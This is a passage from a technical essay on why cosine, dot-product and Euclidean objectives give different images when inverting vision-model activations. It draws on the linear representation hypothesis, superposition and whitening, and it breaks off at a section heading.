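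Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models*, use the mixed objective with n = 4 to find which combinations of two features InceptionV1 can produce. They treat the activations of two neurons as a two-dimensional vector and search for images at 60 target angles spaced evenly around the circle, with five noise seeds. They decided against the cosine alone because an image that barely activates either neuron could still score well if the proportions were right.

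In one pair of early-layer neurons, the two neurons respond to gratings of opposite orientation. Photographs rarely activate both, and the search could barely do so either. Other pairs rarely fire together on photographs but did so readily in synthesised images. Hamblin and colleagues also compared two pairs whose responses to photographs are uncorrelated. In the first pair, increasing either neuron's activation reduced the other's proportionally, while in the second, both neurons could come close to their maximum together.

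So some directions seem unreachable, at least for this kind of search. This can happen when the target is an average or sum of several activations, but not when it comes from a single photograph. A direction objective still returns an image in such cases, and readers can't tell from the image alone that the search failed to reach the target direction. Hamblin and colleagues therefore plot the activation each image achieved.

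### Images from CLIP and DINO embeddings

Much of the recent work with direction objectives targets embeddings, the vectors that an image encoder produces for whole images. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, trained to raise the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image and its description. *Generating Physically Sound Designs from Text and a Set of Physical Constraints* (2026) explains that CLIP can therefore be used to score how well an image matches a phrase. A program computes the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a canvas and a phrase, backpropagates through the frozen image encoder, and changes the canvas to raise the similarity. Deep Daze does this by adjusting a small network that represents the image, and CLIPDraw does it by adjusting pen strokes.

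Cosine similarity is a natural choice here because CLIP's training used it. These systems are poor evidence against Euclidean distance, though, because the two measures rank images identically when the embeddings have length 1.

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) provides evidence about priors. It maximises the cosine between an image's CLIP embedding and a target embedding from text or another image. It builds the image as a sum of layers of increasing resolution, from a single pixel to 224 by 224, and adjusts all the layers at once. At each of 100 steps, it averages the gradient over 32 randomly shifted copies with added noise, and over three CLIP models. The results include recognisable volcanic eruptions and a winter night in Cambridge.

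Fort and Whitaker's ablation keeps the cosine score and adds the other parts in turn. Adjusting pixels directly gives noise-like adversarial patterns. Adding the shifts, the noise and the three models produces some structure, but the image is not coherent. Adding the layers of different resolutions makes it readable. They show this with example images, not a test on viewers, but the difference they describe is large. The network also matters, since they found that some CLIP models were particularly bad at generating images, for no obvious reason.

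*Playing with Vision Embeddings*, a blog post, reports similar results for DINOv3, an encoder that learns from images without text. Its small version reduces a picture to 384 numbers. The post takes a photograph of an alpine landscape and searches for an image whose embedding has the highest cosine with the photograph's. It tries this with raw pixels, with raw pixels plus random crops and other alterations, and with an untrained transformer that generates the image. The transformer, combined with a total variation penalty, gives clear mountains, snow and a lake. The images are more saturated than the originals, and objects appear in the wrong place or more than once. Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversions from fully connected layers, which used Euclidean matching, also repeated and moved objects, so both objectives can produce these faults.

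The post also uses about 12,000 directions from a sparse autoencoder, which do not come from any one photograph, and adds pairs of them together. Adding the directions for corn kernels and a triumphal arch produces an arch made of corn, while adding those for corn kernels and screws produces screws lying on top of corn. Both images are readable, but the addition alone does not predict how the two concepts will combine. Being readable also does not make the images faithful to the network.

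A high cosine does not guarantee a readable image. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) start with a white canvas and propose changes to one colour value of one pixel at a time, keeping a change only if it raises the cosine with the target. After 50,000 proposed changes, the canvas is still nearly blank, with fewer than 1 per cent of its values altered on average.

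For CLIP, the targets were phrases such as "a photo of a" followed by an ImageNet class. These canvases reached an average cosine of 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs and 0.18 for an untouched canvas. For DINOv3, the target was the average embedding of 50 photographs of a class. The canvases had a lower average cosine than the photographs (0.54 compared with 0.58) but a higher median (0.64 compared with 0.61). The same number of random changes did not have this effect, so the effect depends on the search.

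Gupta and colleagues also blended each canvas gradually into a photograph of the target. The cosine often fell sharply before recovering near the photograph, which suggests that the canvas is not just a faint version of the target. The canvases are much like the metamers from late layers, except that the search used the cosine from the start. They are sensitive to image transformations, so the random shifts that Fort and Whitaker use would probably rule out many of them.

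The same problem can arise when the search is over an embedding instead of pixels. *Training-Free Diffusion Priors for Text-to-Image Generation via Optimization-based Visual Inversion* (2025) searches for an image embedding with a high cosine to a text embedding, then passes it to a generative model that produces the image. The cosine alone does not keep the embedding among those of realistic images, so the method also penalizes its distance from the average embedding of a large photo collection, measured relative to how much real embeddings vary in each direction. This penalty restores some control over the embedding's length, which cosine ignores.

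### Comparisons between the losses

The matched comparison that is missing for InceptionV1 seems to be missing for other networks too. No published study appears to vary only the loss on intermediate activations and compare how readable the images are. *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) trains networks to turn an object detector's activations back into images, and finds the same general trends in the reconstructions whether the loss is squared pixel error or either of two measures of visual similarity. But all of these losses compare the reconstructed image with the original, so the result doesn't show how best to compare h with v.

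The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from privacy research. In *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) try to recover the photographs used to train a small classifier on top of a large pretrained encoder. They first estimate the photographs' embeddings from the classifier's weights, then invert those embeddings into images. For the inversion, they take an existing method and replace its squared distance with cosine similarity. They keep its deep image prior, in which an untrained convolutional network generates the image and optimization adjusts that network's weights.

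Oz and colleagues switched from squared distance to cosine because the estimated embeddings often had very different lengths from the real ones, and squared distance was highly sensitive to this. To demonstrate the problem, they took a photograph's true embedding from DINO, a predecessor of DINOv3, and multiplied it by 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 10 before inverting it with squared distance. The images changed a great deal, and some became hard to recognise. Rescaling the target can't affect the cosine, so the switch removed the problem. They otherwise report similar image quality with the two losses.

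With a strong prior, a suitable network and a target of the right length, Euclidean matching did about as well as the cosine objective. This is a fairly direct counterexample to the idea that it cannot give readable images from deep activations. In an ordinary inversion, the target comes from a real photograph and so has the right length. A wrong length therefore can't explain the unreadable images in the classic experiments or the metamer studies, but it could well matter for the averages in an activation atlas, which are too short.

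Oz and colleagues compared the losses only briefly and did not ask viewers to judge the images. The result also may not extend to other networks. Their method worked best on DINO and a standard vision transformer, while DINOv2 and convolutional networks such as VGG were harder to invert. On CLIP, it gave poor results even with the cosine objective, and they used a diffusion model to generate the images instead.

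## The view that direction carries the content

Caricatures and activation grids may be readable simply because networks store a picture's content as directions. This view rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which has a good deal of support, mostly from language models.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the version of the hypothesis that most researchers start from. A feature is a property of the input that the network responds to, such as a curve or a dog's snout. Each feature has its own direction W, and when several features are present at strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation is

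h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Under this formula, features combine by addition, each feature keeps the same direction whatever else is in the picture, and a feature's strength is the amount of h along its direction. The directions don't have to line up with the channels. Suppose fur has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and pointed ears have (0.8, −0.6). A picture with fur at strength 10 and ears at strength 5 then has the activation (10, 5). Neither channel stands for fur or ears, but the dot product of (10, 5) with the fur direction gives 10, and with the ear direction it gives 5.

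Only the step from features to activations has to be linear. Detecting fur from pixels is certainly not.

Elhage and colleagues argue that this format suits neural networks because most of their computation is linear. A neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction, but recovering a feature stored another way would take several layers. A neuron that matches a template also fires more strongly as the match improves, which makes strength a matter of degree.

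Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), later called this definition confusing because it mixes the idea that every feature is a single direction with the idea that features are linear in the mathematical sense. Linear features add, and a more intense version of a feature is a longer version of the same vector. Olah thinks linearity matters much more than each feature being a single direction. If features are linear, changing a vector's length changes only the feature's intensity, so changing what the feature means requires changing the angle. This is about as close as the hypothesis comes to the claim that direction carries the content.

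Olah also notes that a bias can shift the zero point, which matters for cosine objectives because they measure angles from the origin. Suppose every activation contains a constant part, (10, 0), and fur adds to the second entry. An image with fur at strength 2 has the activation (10, 2), and an image without fur has (10, 0). The cosine between them is 0.98. Subtracting the constant part first would reveal the difference.

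### What this implies for the dot product

If the hypothesis holds, we can substitute the sum of features for the target v:

h·v = x₁(h·W₁) + x₂(h·W₂) + …

When the feature directions are at right angles, each h·W is the strength of one feature in the synthesised image, and the dot product weights it by that feature's strength in the photograph. If the photograph has fur at 10 and ears at 1, an extra unit of fur raises the dot product ten times as much as an extra unit of ears. The search therefore exaggerates the photograph's strongest features at that layer, which probably helps a viewer.

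The dot product also ignores unrelated content. Suppose the target is a fox at strength 5, and the image shows the fox at that strength plus some trees, also at strength 5 and in a direction at right angles to the fox. The dot product is 25, the same as for an exact match. The squared distance is also 25, the same as for a blank activation, even though a viewer would see a fox among trees. The dot product's tolerance could be useful when the target comes from a single position in the image and a recognisable object needs some surroundings.

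All this assumes that the features a viewer cares about are directions in the layer under study. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all features are linear, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has known counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. Most papers rely on the weak form, which is hard to refute because any counterexample can be dismissed as one of the features that aren't linear. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. By that standard, evidence about gender in a language model doesn't establish that fur is a direction in a middle layer of InceptionV1.

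Some features may also have a direction along which magnitude doesn't measure how strongly the feature is present. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes features that seem to encode a coordinate along a line, such as the value of a sine. Halving such a feature would change the value it encodes rather than weaken the same value.

### Park, Choe and Veitch's formalisation

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) is the best-known attempt to make the hypothesis precise. It analyzes the last step of a language model, where a vector c represents the text so far and each possible next word has its own vector u. The probability of a word is proportional to the exponential of c·u.

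A concept, in their sense, is something that can change while everything else stays the same, such as the change from male to female. "King" and "queen" differ only in this concept, as do "man" and "woman". The concept has a linear representation if the difference between the two word vectors points the same way for every such pair, so that u(queen) − u(king) and u(woman) − u(man) are both positive multiples of the same vector w.

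Two other common meanings of "linear" follow from this definition and a matching one for contexts. The first concerns measurement. The logarithm of the odds of "queen" over "king" is

c·u(queen) − c·u(king) = c·(u(queen) − u(king)) = α(c·w)

where α is a positive number that depends on the pair of words. A dot product with w therefore reads off the concept. The second concerns intervention: there is a vector that, when added to c, makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without affecting, say, the choice between English and French. The concept vector w has no particular length in this scheme, but the length of c does matter. Doubling c doubles the log-odds and makes the model more confident.

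#### Why the Euclidean inner product is not privileged

An inner product combines two vectors into a number and defines angles and lengths. The ordinary dot product is the Euclidean one. Park and colleagues point out that training gives no reason to prefer it. If we transform every word vector u by an invertible matrix A and every context vector c by the inverse transpose of A, every c·u stays the same, and so does every probability. Training depends only on these probabilities, so both versions of the model have the same training loss.

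The angles between concepts do change. For example, the concept vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles. If A sends (x, y) to (x + y, y), they become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The model behaves as before, so the original right angle can't have been a fact about its behaviour.

Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product on other grounds. They call two concepts causally separable if they can vary freely of each other. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A causal inner product is one that puts all separable concepts at right angles. They also assume that knowing one such concept for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary reveals nothing about the other. This narrows the choice but leaves one free number per dimension, and the simplest option is

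⟨w, z⟩ = wᵀ Cov(u)⁻¹ z

where Cov(u) is the covariance of the word vectors. This amounts to whitening the space, which means rescaling it so that all directions have equal variance, and then taking ordinary dot products.

They tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words lined up with the concept's direction much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats". The directions of most separable concepts were close to right angles to each other under the causal inner product. They were surprised to find that this was also largely true under the Euclidean one, although a concept for word frequency overlapped with many others. In the smaller Gemma-2B, the Euclidean product did not capture the meanings, but the causal one still did.

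The near-right angles are weaker evidence than they appear. Lee and colleagues describe later work showing that even random concepts are nearly at right angles in high-dimensional spaces, and that whitening alone can produce this pattern. The agreement between word pairs seems more convincing to me.

#### What carries over to images

This argument applies to direction objectives as well as Euclidean matching, because cosine similarity and the dot product between two activations also depend on the choice of inner product. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that the common versions of the hypothesis don't require an inner product, and that researchers need one only when they measure things. Cosines require an inner product only up to an overall scale, while lengths, distances and reconstruction errors require the scale as well. Cosine similarity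 therefore assumes only slightly less than squared distance does.

An image classifier leaves less freedom to transform the space. A ReLU, the operation that sets negative values to zero, acts on each channel separately, so mixing channels would generally change what the network computes. We can still rescale them. If we multiply the fur channel by 10 and divide the next layer's fur weights by 10, the network's output is unchanged, but the activations (2, 1) and (1, 2) become (20, 1) and (10, 2), and their cosine rises from 0.80 to 0.99. The angle between two activations can therefore change while the network's function stays the same. Yao and colleagues argue that a quantity that changes in this way belongs to a particular set of weights, not to the function the network computes.

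Park and colleagues do not address intermediate layers, where most feature inversion takes place. Lee and colleagues find that the related theory doesn't apply to those layers either, and note that experiments tend to show the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Nobody seems to know why the structure is clearest there. A follow-up by Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extends the formalisation to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal, which brings it closer to the features of an image classifier.

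### Superposition

A layer with 512 channels can hold at most 512 directions at right angles to each other, but a network trained on ImageNet probably needs more features than that. Superposition is the idea that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly at right angles. The number of such directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

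Storing more features than dimensions causes interference, in which each active feature makes others look slightly active. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so interference between them does less damage.

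Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that if at most k of m features are active at once, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to read every feature with a dot product to within a fixed error. A non-linear decoder needs only about k log(m/k). In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) report strong superposition in four families of trained open language models, with squared overlaps between vectors that shrink in inverse proportion to the model's width. In 512 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.04, so a feature at strength 10 would change the dot-product reading of an unrelated feature by about 0.4.

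Under superposition, each coordinate mixes many features and means little by itself. An exact Euclidean match has to reproduce all 512 coordinates, including small values that may be mostly interference. The plain dot product measures only how far h extends along v, so changes to h in the 511 dimensions orthogonal to v don't affect it.

Even an exact match doesn't guarantee the right features. In the pentagon, the five directions add up to zero, so adding an equal amount of every feature leaves the activation unchanged. Natural images presumably avoid such combinations because few features are active at once, but a search that starts from random noise may not. This might partly explain why late-layer metamers are unrecognizable. Direction objectives have the same problem, because two images with the same activation also have the same dot product and cosine with any target.

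Superposition also creates a problem for the dot product. Garg and colleagues distinguish the vector that a feature adds to the activation from the vector that reads the feature out, and the two can differ. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) and "happy" adds (0.8, 0.6). The vector (1, −1.33) reads out "cat" correctly, since its dot product is 1 with the "cat" vector and 0 with the "happy" vector. But a direction objective would use the cat activation, (1, 0). An image with "happy" at strength 2 and no cat has the activation (1.6, 1.2), which scores 1.6, while an image with "cat" at the right strength scores only 1.

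Whitening can fix this. If the two features occur independently and vary equally, multiplying (1, 0) by the inverse covariance of the activations gives exactly (1, −1.33). Park and colleagues use the same operation to turn a concept's word vector into the vector for intervening on that concept. This correction may be why whitening improved the activation atlas, though it can only be approximate when there are more features than dimensions.

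### Evidence from vision models

The newest theoretical support comes from Uselis, Dittadi and Oh's *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026). They ask what embeddings must look like for a linear classifier to recognise familiar concepts in new combinations, such as a person on a cat. They require the classifier to label every combination correctly after training on any suitable subset, and to give the same probabilities whichever subset it was trained on.

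For concepts with two values each, and a standard loss and training method, they prove that an embedding must then be a sum of one vector per concept. Changing one concept must also move the embedding at right angles to the change made by any other. With ten such concepts, 20 vectors would account for all 1,024 combinations. The proof relies on this kind of training tending towards the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes. For the boundary to stay the same for every subset, changing a concept has to shift the embedding by the same amount each time.

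Uselis and colleagues then tested CLIP, SigLIP (a similar model) and DINO on images that vary systematically in properties such as shape, size and colour. They estimated each concept's vector by averaging the embeddings of all images that share a value. Sums of these vectors explained 40 to 60 per cent of the variation after whitening, compared with 12 to 42 per cent for a random baseline. The average cosine was about 0.54 between directions for the same concept and about 0.1 between directions for different concepts. Models that fitted the additive pattern better also did better on unseen combinations.

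This supports the claim that visual concepts add, but only as a rough description, because the sum leaves around half the variation unexplained. The condition about giving the same probabilities is also strict, and real models may generalise fairly well without meeting it. The study concerns the final embeddings of modern encoders, while the classic inversion experiments used the inner layers of older classifiers.

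### Three arguments that length drops out

The hypothesis describes how features combine, which is a separate question from whether a network ignores the length of a whole activation. The arguments that it ignores length are based on architecture and training.

#### Scaling in ReLU networks

*Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias* (2022) sets out the argument for networks without biases, the constants that a layer adds to its results. Multiply the input to a layer by a positive number s:

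1. A convolution adds up inputs multiplied by weights, so its output is also multiplied by s.
2. A ReLU keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Scaling doesn't change any signs, so the output is again multiplied by s.
3. Taking the maximum or the average over neighbouring positions has the same property, and so does a fully connected layer without a bias.

By the last layer, every class score is s times what it was, so the ranking of the classes is unchanged. The same is true if the scaling starts at any other layer or at the image itself, where scaling the pixel values around zero changes the contrast. In such a network, the length of an activation partly reflects contrast, which a viewer would hardly count as content.

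The network's confidence does change. Tripling the scores from 2 and 1 to 6 and 3 raises the first class's softmax probability from 73 to 95 per cent.

The argument fails for networks with biases, which include AlexNet, VGG and InceptionV1. Suppose one class has the score t + 3 and another has 2t, where t grows in proportion to the activation. The first class has the higher score at t = 2 (5 against 4), but the second does at t = 4 (8 against 7). How often scaling the activation changes the top class in practice depends on the size of the biases relative to the activations.

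The argument also requires scaling the whole layer at once. If we double the activation at a single position, that patch of the image counts for more relative to the others, and the ranking can change even without biases. The argument therefore supports only limited conclusions about activation grids, which treat positions separately.

#### Normalisation layers

Transformers usually normalise an activation before each step of computation. RMSNorm divides it by the square root of the average squared entry, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.85, 1.13). *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) shows that this exactly projects the activation onto a sphere whose radius is the square root of the number of dimensions. A learned rescaling of each channel follows, but it does not restore the original length. LayerNorm, the older method, first subtracts the average of the entries. *Geometric Interpretation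 of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) found that this extra step made little difference in the language models it compared, because their activations already had almost no component in the direction it removes.

If every computation in a network starts by discarding a vector's length, training would tend to favor storing information in the vector's direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests this as one possible cause of linear representations, but calls the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis almost certainly false for transformers.

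Length can still matter in networks that normalise their activations. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) shows that the small constant that prevents division by zero leaves very short vectors shorter than the rest. More importantly, a transformer normalises a copy of the activation and adds the result of each step back to the original, which keeps its length. Adding (5, 0) to (3, 4) turns it by about 27 degrees, but adding it to (30, 40) turns it by only about 4. Later layers therefore have more difficulty redirecting a longer activation. AlexNet, VGG and InceptionV1 have neither LayerNorm nor RMSNorm, so this argument doesn't apply to the networks behind most of the classic images.

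#### Training with a cosine loss

CLIP's cosine loss does not depend on the lengths of the embeddings. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) describes this as an implicit assumption that length carries no information relevant to the task. Training on dot products instead would let the model use length.

Cosine training still lengthens embeddings as a side effect. Each step moves an embedding at right angles to its current direction, so a step of size 1 takes an embedding of length 5 to length √26, or about 5.1. *The Hidden Pitfalls of the Cosine Similarity Loss* (2024) proves that optimising this loss can only make embeddings grow, and finds that they do grow in practice.

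The length can still carry information. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) finds that it comes to reflect the model's confidence, even though the loss doesn't require this. The argument also applies only to the final embedding, since earlier layers can use length.

### Overall length and the strength of a feature

Discussions of direction and length often mix up the length of the whole activation with the strength of one feature in it. The hypothesis gives a meaning to the strength of a feature. It doesn't assign one to overall length. If fur and ears have directions of length 1 at right angles, the difference looks like this:

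| Fur | Ears | Overall length | Angle from the fur direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 53° |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0° |
| 6 | 4 | 7.2 | 34° |
| 6 | 8 | 10 | 53° |

The vectors in the first two rows have the same length but represent quite different animals. Doubling only the fur, as in the third row, changes both the vector's length and its direction, so a cosine objective would detect the change. Only the last row, where every feature doubles, leaves the cosine unchanged. A cosine objective therefore preserves the strength of each feature relative to the others and loses only a factor common to all of them.

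The hypothesis implies that doubling an activation doubles every feature in it (if the zero point is at the origin), but it gives no reason to think that the network, or a person, would treat the result as the same picture. Length also isn't well defined without an inner product, as Yao and colleagues' analysis shows. In the rescaling example, multiplying the fur channel by 10 changed the lengths of activations without changing how much fur was in any picture.

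Ignoring the common scale factor removes only one constraint. In a layer with 512 channels, an exact Euclidean match fixes 512 numbers, and an exact match in direction fixes 511. If length were irrelevant to content, requiring the right length should do little harm by itself, since the original photograph has that length too. The plain dot product relaxes the match much more, but only by tolerating errors in direction, which is hard to justify on the grounds that direction carries the content.

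The unreadable images are the more serious problem for this view. The features of the deep inversions and the metamers already point in nearly the right direction, and the network usually gives these images the right label. If direction carries the content, their features have the right content, but people still can't see it in the images.

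## The view that the Euclidean loss itself causes the failure

Another explanation is that squared distance is a bad guide for a search that starts from noise because it penalises the length of h, and that the same search would reach a better image without this penalty. This explanation involves no claim about what directions mean.

### The pull of each objective

The gradient of an objective with respect to h shows which way the search tries to move the activation. This pull has a part along h, which makes h longer or shorter, and a part across h, which turns it. Writing θ for the angle between h and v, and halving the squared distance to make the comparison easier, gives:

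| Objective | Pull on h | Part along h | Part across h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, halved | v − h | ‖v‖ cos θ − ‖h‖ | ‖v‖ sin θ |
| Dot product | v | ‖v‖ cos θ | ‖v‖ sin θ |
| Cosine similarity | v/(‖h‖‖v‖) − cos θ · h/‖h‖² | 0 | sin θ/‖h‖ |

The gradients of squared distance and the dot product turn h towards v equally strongly. They differ only in the term −‖h‖, which shortens h. If only one of them gives readable images when everything else is equal, the length penalty must be responsible.

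Reinbold and Westermann (2020), in *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks*, derive the gradient of the atlas objective, the dot product times the nth power of the cosine. Their formula implies that the gradient's turning effect on h, relative to its lengthening effect, is n + 1 times as strong as under the plain dot product. The gradient also contains the factor cosⁿ θ, so it vanishes when h is at right angles to v. With n = 4 and a cosine of 0.1, the turning effect is only 0.05 per cent of the dot product's. This is probably why *Simple Activation Atlas* keeps its cosine factor at or above 0.1, since a search that starts from noise may well start nearly at right angles to the target.

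### Why a poor match shrinks

Suppose the search has reached some angle θ and can't improve it for the moment, but can still change the length of h. The squared distance is

‖h‖² + ‖v‖² − 2‖h‖‖v‖ cos θ

Its derivative with respect to ‖h‖ is 2‖h‖ − 2‖v‖ cos θ, which is zero when

‖h‖ = ‖v‖ cos θ

Substituting this length back in leaves a loss of ‖v‖² − ‖v‖² cos² θ, or ‖v‖² sin² θ. For a target of length 5:

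| Cosine | Best length | Loss at best length | Loss at length 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 24.75 | 45 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 22.75 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 18.75 | 25 |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 12.75 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 5 |

Shrinking a badly aligned, full-strength activation to a tenth of its length can cut its Euclidean loss from 45 to 24.75. An activation as long as the target must be within 60 degrees of it to have a lower loss than a blank, whose loss is 25. The dot product has no such threshold, because a stronger response scores higher at any angle below 90 degrees.

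Shrinking h is probably also easier than turning it. Lowering the image's contrast weakens most responses at once, whereas turning h towards a fox means coordinating thousands of pixels. The image prior adds to the problem, since a smoothness penalty is also lower for a fainter image. At a cosine of 0.1, the best possible length reduces the loss by only 1 per cent (cos² θ) compared with a blank image, and even a light penalty could outweigh that.

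However, shrinking h doesn't trap the optimization in activation space, because squared distance has a single minimum there, at v, and the turning force doesn't fade as h shrinks. A short vector is also easier to turn. A sideways step of 0.5 turns a vector of length 0.5 by 45 degrees, but one of length 5 by only about 6. Shrinking can do lasting harm only if the network or the prior then keeps h from moving toward v. For example, weakening the image might switch off units needed to match the target, causing the missing-gradient problem that Feather and colleagues met. Recording the length of h throughout an inversion would show whether this happens, but Mahendran and Vedaldi report only the final errors.

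Dividing both vectors by their own lengths before comparing them removes the incentive to shrink, because the squared distance then reduces to 2 − 2cos θ. The problem is therefore applying Euclidean distance to vectors of different lengths, not the distance itself. Mahendran and Vedaldi instead divide the whole loss by ‖v‖², which changes its balance with the prior but leaves the best length at ‖v‖ cos θ, so the incentive to shrink remains.

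### Units that are silent in the target

The length penalty is a sum over units, so part of it falls on units that are zero in the target. Suppose a position has 512 channels, of which 50 have a value of 3 and the other 462 are zero. The squared length of this target is 450. If an image reproduces the 50 active channels exactly but also produces a 1 in every other channel, its squared distance from the target is 462, slightly worse than the 450 for an image that produces no response at all. Its dot product with the target is 450, the same as for an exact match. Its cosine drops from 1 to 0.70, because the stray responses make h longer without making it any better aligned.

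Reinbold and Westermann point out that an image that excites one feature usually excites many others to a lesser extent. Stripes, for example, might excite a cross detector as much as a stripe detector. Squared distance would count the cross response as an error even if no picture of stripes could avoid it. Mahendran and Vedaldi, by contrast, describe their caricature objective as "ignoring the inactive components".

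There is a case for penalizing stray responses, though. If a wheel detector doesn't respond to a photograph of a fox, that is information about the photograph, and the dot product leaves the search free to add wheels. The penalty also doesn't rule out the right answer, because the original photograph has no stray responses relative to its own activation. It could only do harm by misdirecting the search.

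A similar problem arises with class scores. *Feature Visualization* compares maximising a class's raw score with maximising its probability after the softmax, and reports better-looking images from the raw score. The usual explanation is that the easiest way to raise a class's probability is to suppress the other classes, which doesn't require showing the class at all. But the paper also suggests that the softmax may be harder to optimise through. The same doubt applies to squared distance, which a search can reduce by suppressing stray responses instead of building the missing features.

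Mahendran and Vedaldi also defined a masked Euclidean loss, which sums the squared differences over a chosen subset of entries. They used it to study parts of a layer, such as the central 5 by 5 positions. In one AlexNet-like network, whose early filters form two groups, inverting each group alone showed that one mainly carries colour and the other sharper edges and brightness. The same loss could exclude every channel that is inactive in the target, but they did not use it for this.

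### Targets that no image reaches

Sometimes the best match is poor because no image comes closer to the target description, as happens with the object-detector templates that have negative weights. Mahendran and Vedaldi add that setting those weights to zero doesn't solve the problem, because usually there is still no image with the resulting description.

Mahendran and Vedaldi also compare the two approaches on these templates. HOGgle inverts the template with its negative weights removed, while their own method maximises the detector's score. The maximised images show finer details, such as a bicycle wheel and the top of a bottle. HOGgle's images have stronger and straighter edges, such as along the roof of a car. This is one of the few side-by-side comparisons of inversion and a dot product objective, but the objective isn't the only difference between the methods. HOGgle also builds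 its images from a dictionary learned from natural images, which Mahendran and Vedaldi suspect makes its edges straighter.

The averages in an activation atlas may have the same problem. Suppose a layer can respond to fur, (5, 0), or to water, (0, 5), at any strength, but not to both at once. The average of the two is (2.5, 2.5), which no image can produce. Euclidean matching gives (2.5, 0) or (0, 2.5), which is fur or water at half strength. The cosine is 0.71 for either one at any strength, so it doesn't determine the strength. The dot product increases with strength, so maximizing it keeps strengthening whichever one the search finds first. The resulting image clearly shows fur or water, but it doesn't show that the target was a mixture.

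How much this matters for real atlases depends on how much the activations in a cell differ, and the layout groups similar activations together. This also can't explain why inversions of single photographs are unreadable, because the photograph itself matches the target.

### High-variance directions and whitening

Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and squared distance mostly reflects differences in the high-variance directions. Suppose photographs vary with a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. The average squared difference between two photographs is then 200 in the first direction and 2 in the second. An inversion could match the first direction exactly, take the second from an unrelated photograph, and on average have a squared error of about 1 per cent of the average squared distance between photographs. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014)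 did not square the distances, so on their scale the error is about 10 per cent. If the details that make an image recognisable lie in low-variance directions, an inversion with a low error could miss them entirely.

Whitening gives all directions equal weight. The atlas notebook does it in three steps:

1. Collect activations from a middle layer of InceptionV1, multiply every pair of channels together, and average the products over all the activations. This gives a 512 by 512 matrix.
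2. Invert the matrix and call the result S.
3. Multiply the target by S before taking its dot product with h.

In the two-direction example, if the activations average zero, S multiplies the first entry by 0.01 and the second by 1. A target of (10, 1), which is one standard deviation in each direction, becomes (0.1, 1). For an exact match, the first direction contributes 100 to the dot product before whitening and the second contributes 1. After whitening, each contributes 1.

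*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* leaves open why whitening helps. Besides correcting for overlap between features, whitening may help because images can push activations further in the directions where photographs vary more. Suppose a search can move h by one standard deviation in total, which is 10 along the first direction or 1 along the second. The plain dot product with the target (10, 1) is then highest near (10, 0.01), where the second feature is almost absent. The whitened dot product is highest at about (7.1, 0.7), which has the same proportions as the target. So without whitening, a dot product objective may not even favour the target's direction, because it favours the directions in which activations vary most.

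The notebook's matrix also includes the average activation, since the code doesn't subtract it first. This reduces the weight of anything that all photographs share. In the earlier example layer, every activation has a constant part, (10, 0), and fur adds to the second entry. If half of all photographs contain fur at strength 2, multiplying the target (10, 2) by S gives (0, 1), so the dot product measures only fur.

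The code whitens inconsistently, though. It uses the whitened target in the dot product but divides by the ordinary length of h to get its "cosine". That ratio is highest when h points along Sv rather than v, and for the target (10, 1) these two directions are 79 degrees apart. This inconsistency has no effect if the cosine factor stays at its floor of 0.1, but with whitening on, whether it stays there depends on the length of Sv.

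A fully whitened cosine would also divide by whitened lengths. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) describes this as measuring the angle under the Mahalanobis metric, and treats whitening as a choice of coordinates. High-variance directions also dominate the unwhitened dot product and cosine, so their dominance alone can't explain why these objectives would do better than squared distance.

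#### Comparison with the causal inner product

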